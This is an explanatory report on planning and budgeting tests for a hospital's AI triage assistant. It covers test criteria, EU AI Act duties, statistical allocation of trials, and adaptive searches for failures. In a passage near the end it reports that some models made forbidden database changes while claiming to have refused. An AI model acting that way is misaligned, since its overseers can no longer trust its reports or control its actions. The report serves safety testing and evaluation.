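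A weaker example requires that a prison sentencing system not discriminate between racial groups "based on the specified fairness metric". Until someone names the metric and the largest acceptable gap, two testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about which metric to use.

A precise threshold can also be a poor one. One sample criterion requires an explainability tool to map every relationship between a nuclear plant model's inputs and outputs with an average accuracy of at least 99.9%. Testers probably couldn't list every relationship, and the average could hide a serious error in one of them. Another criterion requires a video service to fill at least 40% of a viewer's homepage with documentaries after the viewer has watched three. That is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't show that the viewer wants more documentaries.

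Even the simple criterion of 95% accuracy for an image recogniser is incomplete unless it also specifies a sample size or, as in the plan, requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 95%.

### Whether a test is worth its burden

A well-designed test may still cost more than its result is worth. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and regulators must decide how much testing they can reasonably demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU legal principle that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Several of them work for the European AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

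To provide enough information about a risk, an evaluation should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to that risk, and follow sound measurement methods. An evaluation that every model passes, or that no model can pass, does not detect such changes.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. For example, if the hospital could remove the assistant's permission to cancel appointments, it would not need to run thousands of trials to show that wrongful cancellations are rare.

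Balance means the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how certain the estimates are, and how large the developer is. Labelling thousands of messages is reasonable when missing one could kill someone, but excessive for checking whether the assistant's replies sound friendly.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to costly ones only if the results show they are needed. Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

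| Test | What the model does | Burden | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Works on code segments that contain planted flaws | Low | Screening |
| BountyBench | Performs a wider range of attack tasks in more realistic conditions | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | Shows how far the model gets and where it fails |
| CyberGym | Finds and exploits a larger, more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest | Gives the most reliable estimate |

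If a model clearly fails even when testers show it where to look, it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and a regulator might require no further testing. If the model succeeds, that is only weak evidence of danger because the task is artificially easy, so the regulator would then ask for one of the harder tests. All three tests can count as necessary because each provides a level of information that the other two can't provide with as little effort.

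A low capability score, including a failed screening test, is convincing evidence that a model lacks the capability only if the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. If other evidence already suggests that a model would pass the screening test, testers can save time by starting with the harder test.

The hospital can also start with a small screening test, in which a failure counts against the assistant. Suppose the hospital first tries 50 plainly worded emergencies and sends the assistant back if the assistant misses three or more. An assistant that catches 85% of such messages would fail about 99% of the time, while one that catches 99% would fail about 1% of the time. Passing would show only that the full test is worth running. If two nurses each spend a minute on every message, labelling the full performance sample takes about 290 hours, which the hospital saves whenever a poor version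 fails the screen.

Deciding what is balanced still takes judgement. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack an agreed method for comparing how informative different evaluations are.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets testing duties for high-risk systems, and the main ones fall on the provider, here the assistant's supplier. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in 2026, requires testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Providers must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable, and review the risks using data collected after release.

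*Article 10* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data and altered inputs.

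Together, these articles cover five of the six test areas. None of them mentions testing whether a system's explanations are faithful.

They also don't set numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

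These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to those covered by product safety laws. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | New date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
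| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The hospital assistant could fall into either category. The copy of Annex III on springlex.netlify.app includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which may cover software that flags urgent messages. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines require emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. The supplier should therefore plan for December 2027 unless its lawyers conclude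 that only the later date applies.

### Where risk scores mislead

The ratings in the plan only put failures in order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings can produce a misleading ranking. The performance failure scores 10 and the safety failure 8. If the hospital numbered the five impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the levels would stay in the same order, but the safety failure would score 16 and the performance failure would still score 10.

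Risks with equal scores can also differ greatly in the harm they cause. The fairness and safety failures both score 8, but the fairness failure causes about 350 extra delays a year, while the safety failure puts four patients' lives in danger. Where the hospital has data, it should record these estimates and their uncertainty next to the scores.

Even the likelihood rating is mostly a guess for a deliberate attack, so the security failure's score of 5, the lowest in the plan, could be far too low. A sensible rule is to test every failure with an impact of 4 or 5, whatever its overall score.

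Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a similar protection for agents in banks. Each agent would have a profile that states what it may do and under which conditions. The profile would also include pass-or-fail requirements, and good average performance could not make up for failing one. The proposal is a working draft, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works, and it doesn't cover fairness or explainability.

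A test plan won't cover a failure that nobody has listed. Red teaming can uncover some of these failures, especially if the testers have varied backgrounds, and incidents after release will reveal others. The profiles proposed by Hsu and colleagues also state which uses nobody has assessed, and an agent that encounters such a use must stop, refuse or ask for help. The hospital could do the same by sending any message about a child straight to a nurse.

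Ratings also become outdated. The safety rating assumes that nurses catch three-quarters of the assistant's mistakes, but they may catch fewer once they get used to approving its verdicts. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what an agent proposes. In their scheme, a profile expires after a set period, or earlier if something important changes, such as the model or its tools. They also mention a stricter option of letting a profile lapse after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it.

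The people who rate the risks may not be the ones who bear them. A manager who wants to launch the assistant may consider a missed message a short delay, while the patient who sent it might rate the harm much higher. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of profile, based on an institution's own documents, its own tests, or tests by a qualified independent assessor, and they suggest more assurance for riskier agents.

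An independent assessor has less reason to want the system to pass but doesn't bear the risk either. Article 9 requires providers to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't require them to ask anyone from those groups. The hospital could invite patients, including some who write in a second language, to rate the failures separately from the staff. Where patients and staff rate a failure very differently, the hospital should use the higher rating until it has better evidence.

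## Dividing a fixed test budget among the areas

Suppose the hospital has $20,000 for testing the assistant. The best way to divide it depends on what the hospital wants to learn. To estimate how often the assistant fails in each of the six areas, testers need a random sample of cases from every area. To find the worst failures so that the supplier can fix them, testers should keep returning to the scenarios that look most dangerous. This search gives misleading failure rates, so the hospital needs a separate plan for each aim.

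### A formula for estimating failure rates

If the assistant fails in a share p of cases, the result of one trial has a standard deviation of σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the estimated failure rate after n trials has a variance of σ²/n. The hospital gives each area a weight w for its importance and works out the cost c of one trial there. It then chooses the number of trials in each area to minimize the weighted sum of the variances, Σ w²σ²/n, within the budget B.

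One more trial in an area lowers that area's term by about w²σ²/n², so one more dollar lowers it by w²σ²/(cn²). At the best split, an extra dollar achieves the same in every area. If it achieved more in robustness than in security, the hospital would do better to move a dollar from security to robustness. Setting w²σ²/(cn²) equal to the same constant everywhere and solving for n gives

n ∝ wσ/√c

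The budget determines the scale:

n = B × (wσ/√c) / Σ(wσ√c)

where the sum runs over all six areas. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calls this standard theory. It is the cost-adjusted form of a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published for surveys in 1934. Doubling an area's weight doubles its trials relative to the others, while a price four times as high only halves them.

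The weights and costs below are invented.

| Area | Weight | Expected failure rate | Cost per trial | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3 | 8% | $2 | 1,213 |
| Fairness | 3 | 15% | $4 | 1,129 |
| Robustness | 2 | 16% | $1 | 1,545 |
| Safety | 5 | 1% | $10 | 332 |
| Security | 4 | 2% | $20 | 264 |
| Explainability | 1 | 40% | $8 | 365 |

Most of the expected rates come from the assistant's earlier results. The fairness rate is for second-language writers. An explainability failure is a verdict that stays the same when the cited phrase is removed. The 1% rate for safety assumes that a new safeguard has halved the 2% estimated in the test plan.

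Security gets the fewest trials but the most money, about $5,300, because each attack needs a specialist. The formula covers only the cost of running a trial and checking its result, which Mougan and colleagues separate from the cost of developing a test. The hospital therefore has to pay for labelling messages and building a copy of its booking system before it divides the $20,000.

### Why safety needs a floor

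Safety has the highest weight but gets only 332 trials, because σ is small when failures are rare and even a modest sample then gives a narrow interval. With 332 trials and a failure rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points. That would be excellent for performance, but for safety it is as large as the failure rate itself. Even if all 332 trials ran without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 0.9%, which corresponds to nearly two unnoticed emergencies a year.

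Raising the safety weight is a poor way to get more safety trials. If the hospital doubled it from 5 to 10, safety would still get only 569 trials, while performance would drop from 1,213 to 1,040. Reaching 1,000 safety trials would take a weight of about 25, which is no longer a sensible measure of how safety compares with performance.

A simpler option is a floor, the minimum amount of testing an area must receive whatever its share of the budget. A floor of 1,000 safety trials costs $10,000, and if none failed, the hospital would be able to rule out failure rates above 0.3%. The hospital then applies the formula to the remaining $10,000.

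| Area | Trials without floor | Trials with floor | Margin without floor (points) | Margin with floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,213 | 727 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Fairness | 1,129 | 677 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Robustness | 1,545 | 926 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Safety | 332 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Security | 264 | 158 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Explainability | 365 | 219 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The floor takes 40% of the trials from each of the other areas and widens their margins by 29%. That is acceptable for most of them, but it leaves performance with only 727 urgent messages. The test plan requires about 865 to show that sensitivity is above 90%, so performance needs a floor as well. Those 865 trials cost $1,730, which leaves $8,270 for fairness, robustness, security and explainability.

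The hospital should therefore first work out the floors from the claims it wants to make, and use the formula only to divide the remaining budget. If the floors alone cost more than $20,000, it should drop a claim or find more money, because trimming every test a little could leave it with six tests that support no verdict.

The right floor also depends on what the assistant may do without a person's approval. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. An assistant that only suggests verdicts for a nurse to confirm could start with fewer safety trials than one that acts on its own.

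### How much the inputs matter

The expected failure rates are guesses, and the hospital may have no earlier results to base them on. *Position* (2025), an argument for a sounder theory of AI testing, proposes that testers run a small pilot to estimate σ for each area, then use those estimates to divide the rest of the budget.

A pilot can give a badly wrong estimate when failures are rare. If the true safety failure rate is 1%, a pilot of 30 trials has a 74% chance of producing no failures. The estimated σ would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no further trials to safety. Testers can avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each pilot, which turns 0 out of 30 into 1 out of 32, or about 3%.

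Rough inputs are usually good enough. If the hospital spent a sixth of its money on each area, the weighted sum of the variances would be only 14% higher than with the formula. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found a modest gain when it divided a labelling budget among groups of questions. Its version of Neyman's rule reduced the average squared error to about 84% of the error with uniform random sampling, while an equal split among the groups reduced it to 91%.

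Even the choice of formula matters less than the floor. Hait derives a different rule for testers who check results continuously and need a valid interval for every group throughout. That rule allocates trials in proportion to (wσ/c)^(2/3). With the hospital's inputs, safety would get 338 trials instead of 332.

### New cases or repeated runs

Because agents vary from run to run, testers who can afford 1,000 runs have to choose between running 1,000 cases once and running 200 cases five times. With n cases and k runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

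σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between cases, and the second from differences between runs of the same case. If the total number of runs, nk, is fixed, the second term doesn't change, and only a larger n reduces the first. Running more cases with fewer repeats therefore gives a more precise result.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the variance between runs of the same task (σ_w²). With 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, testing 400 tasks once each would cut the error of the 100-task design by almost half.

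The gain depends on how much of the variance lies between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues found that this share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on the GAIA benchmark, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. If the share were 0.6 for the hospital's performance test, running 1,213 messages once each would give a margin of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for running 243 messages five times each.

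Repeats add little when most cases have a fixed outcome. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved ten, so only 35 gave different results from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

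All of this assumes that a new case costs no more than a repeat. For the hospital it costs more, because nurses have to label each new message. If preparing a message costs *a* times as much as one run, the best number of runs per message is about √(*a* × σ_w²/σ_b²). With *a* = 9 and the share of 0.6 used above, this gives √6 ≈ 2.4, so two or three runs of each message would be sensible.

Repeating tests is also much more valuable for severe failures. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on simulated office systems for a total of 2,128 runs and compared each database before and after to see whether the agent had done damage. No task led to damage on every run. Across 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes led to damage, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. In a smaller follow-up with three other models, the figure was 58%, but this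 was based on only five combinations.

The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in five of its 32 runs. A tester who ran that task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A 95% chance of seeing the damage would require 18 runs. The hospital should therefore spread its random safety trials over as many scenarios as possible to estimate the overall failure rate, and separately repeat the few scenarios in which a failure could kill someone.

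### Searching for the worst failures

Choosing which scenarios to repeat is a different problem from estimating a failure rate. A tester wants to run the scenarios where failures are likely and serious, but doesn't know in advance which ones those are. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles this by keeping a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario and narrowing it as results arrive.

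1. Before any runs, every failure rate from 0% to 100% counts as equally plausible.
2. For each scenario, a program draws a random rate from the plausible range and multiplies it by a score for the impact of a failure.
3. The tester runs the scenario with the highest product.
4. The result updates that scenario's range, and the program draws again.

After f failures and s successes, the range follows a Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) distribution with mean (1 + f)/(2 + f + s). Three invented scenarios illustrate the choice.

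| Scenario | Impact | Results so far | Average plausible rate | Impact × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an operation | 5 | 1 failure in 6 runs | 25% | 1.25 |
| Give the visiting hours | 1 | 4 failures in 4 runs | 83% | 0.83 |
| Move an urgent appointment | 4 | No runs | 50% | 2.0 |

The tester will probably run the third scenario next, because nobody knows yet how it will turn out and a failure would be serious. If that scenario then succeeds five times in a row, its product falls to about 0.6 and the cancellation becomes the most likely choice. Because the draws are random, no scenario is ruled out.

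Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 70 customer-service scenarios from τ-bench's airline section, for which they had recorded 824 runs of an agent built on GPT-4o. Their main version of Thompson sampling also uses details of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures in scenarios that nobody has run yet.

They compared it with simpler methods. Uniform testing goes through the scenarios in turn. The simple risk rule picks a scenario at random a tenth of the time and otherwise runs the one with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. Each method's score is the total impact of the failures it finds, as a percentage of the total that an ideal tester who knew all the results could have found.

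| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Simple risk rule | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling without descriptions | 82% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with descriptions | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

Uniform testing did badly partly because 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed in any recorded run. It used 34% of its 50 runs on these scenarios, while the main method used 3%. But most of the improvement came from considering impact and past failures at all. The simple rule, which a hospital could follow with a spreadsheet, came within four points of the best method with 50 runs. With 100 runs, it was slightly ahead, though chance could explain the difference.

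### Doubts about the result

The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of testing a live agent. Each method received the same stored results, shuffled 30 different ways. This makes the comparison fair, but no method could use more than the 6 to 17 runs recorded for each scenario.

GPT-4o is also an old model that failed often. Under uniform testing, about 22 of 50 runs failed, so the adaptive methods quickly had failures to learn from. If the hospital's assistant fails in 1% of safety scenarios, a search of 50 runs will probably start with a long string of successes, with little except the impact scores to guide it.

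Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set those scores by a fixed rule. A scenario scores 5 if it involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes data and needs payment or confirmation, 3 if it changes data in other ways and 1 if it only provides information. The rule would work poorly at the hospital. Marking a heart attack as routine changes no booking, so it might score 1, the same as giving the wrong visiting hours. The researchers warn that a poor impact score could steer testing away from serious failures.

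Wrong answer keys may distort the search even more than an ordinary test. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, and some of these 70 scenarios may have the same faults. A wrong key can mark correct behavior as a failure every time, so an adaptive method will keep returning to that scenario. The hospital should check a scenario's first few failures by hand before assigning it more runs.

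Finally, the score counts a failure again each time it recurs. The ideal tester scored 250 points in 50 runs, the maximum possible, so every run was a failure with an impact of 5. A handful of scenarios could have produced all 50 failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more kinds of failure. For the hospital, a tenth example of one fault is worth much less than a first example of another, so it should limit the runs per scenario once a fault is clear.

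### Why a search gives biased rates

With 50 runs, the main method found about 44 failures. A tester who treated those runs as a random sample would report a failure rate of 87%, twice the roughly 43% that uniform testing found. The rate is higher because the method targets failures.

Failure rates for individual scenarios are also biased, though less obviously. Suppose a scenario fails half the time. The tester runs it once, abandons it if it succeeds and runs it once more if it fails. The recorded failure rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5% rather than the true 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the general pattern. Here, further runs correct a rate that starts too high, but a rate that starts too low stays wrong because the tester stops running that scenario.

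The bias can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that stopping at a favourable moment, or picking the highest result afterwards, raises the average. A tester who reports only the worst scenario from a search may therefore overstate that scenario's failure rate. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) adds that the usual confidence intervals can be wrong for data collected this way.

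The hospital should estimate its failure rates from a separate random sample. Hait similarly recommends a held-out confirmatory stage after extensive exploration. The hospital also should not assume a scenario is safe because the search found few failures in it, since Maji and Ghose Chowdhury stress that a scenario with few runs is unexamined.

### Human and automated grading

The cost of a trial often depends mainly on who checks the result. For some trials, the cheapest check is also the best. In Khurdi's experiments, one family of models made a forbidden change while reporting that it had refused. A person or model grading the written record could have counted those runs as safe. Comparing the database before and after the runs revealed the change, and a program can do that for almost nothing. The hospital should check the assistant's bookings the same way.

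Judging a written reason is harder to automate. Suppose a nurse's check makes up nearly all of the $8 cost of an explainability trial, and a model can do the check for 20 cents. The hospital could use the $2,920 that pays for 365 nurse-graded trials to have the model grade 2,990 cases and nurses regrade 290 of them, chosen at random. Testers would calculate the failure rate from the model's grades on all 2,990 cases, then correct it by the average difference between the nurses' and the model's grades on the 290.

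If the model disagrees with the nurses on 10% of cases, with errors equally common in both directions, the margin narrows from 5.0 points to about 3.9. If it disagrees on 20%, the margin is about 5.2, slightly wider than with nurses alone. The better of the two judges that Kirgis and colleagues tested was at about that level, so a model like it would not help the hospital here. Without the regraded sample, the hospital could not tell how far off the model's grades were.

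Neyman's rule can also help allocate the human checks. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses it to decide how many items people should code by hand in each group when cheaper automated measures are available for the rest.

### Keeping money for retests

Part of the $20,000 should be kept for testing a revised version, because the supplier will change the assistant if the tests find anything serious. The search should come before the random sample, because it finds faults quickly and a sample collected before the repairs would describe a version that no longer exists.

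The safety test needs its own reserve. If the true rate of severe failures is 1%, a run of 1,000 trials will almost certainly include one, and the first will occur after 100 trials on average, at a cost of about $1,000. If the hospital requires a run with no severe failures, it should stop at the first one, ask for a repair and start again. The repaired version needs all 1,000 trials, but only about $9,000 of the safety money would be left. Holding back $3,000 from the other five areas would cover about three such restarts but widen those areas' margins of error by 20%.

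Testing updates after release will need more money, some of which the hospital might save by rerunning only part of its tests to compare the new version with the old one. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used completed results from several benchmarks to find out how small that part could be. A partial run counted as enough if it rarely misjudged which of two agents was better, covered every group of tasks, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

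Reaching the same verdict took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, and 25% on τ-bench. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, required 90%, and even 95% was too little on SWE-bench Lite. The hospital can't apply these figures to its assistant. But once it has full results for two versions of the assistant, it can replay them in the same way to see how many messages it would have needed to reach the same verdict.
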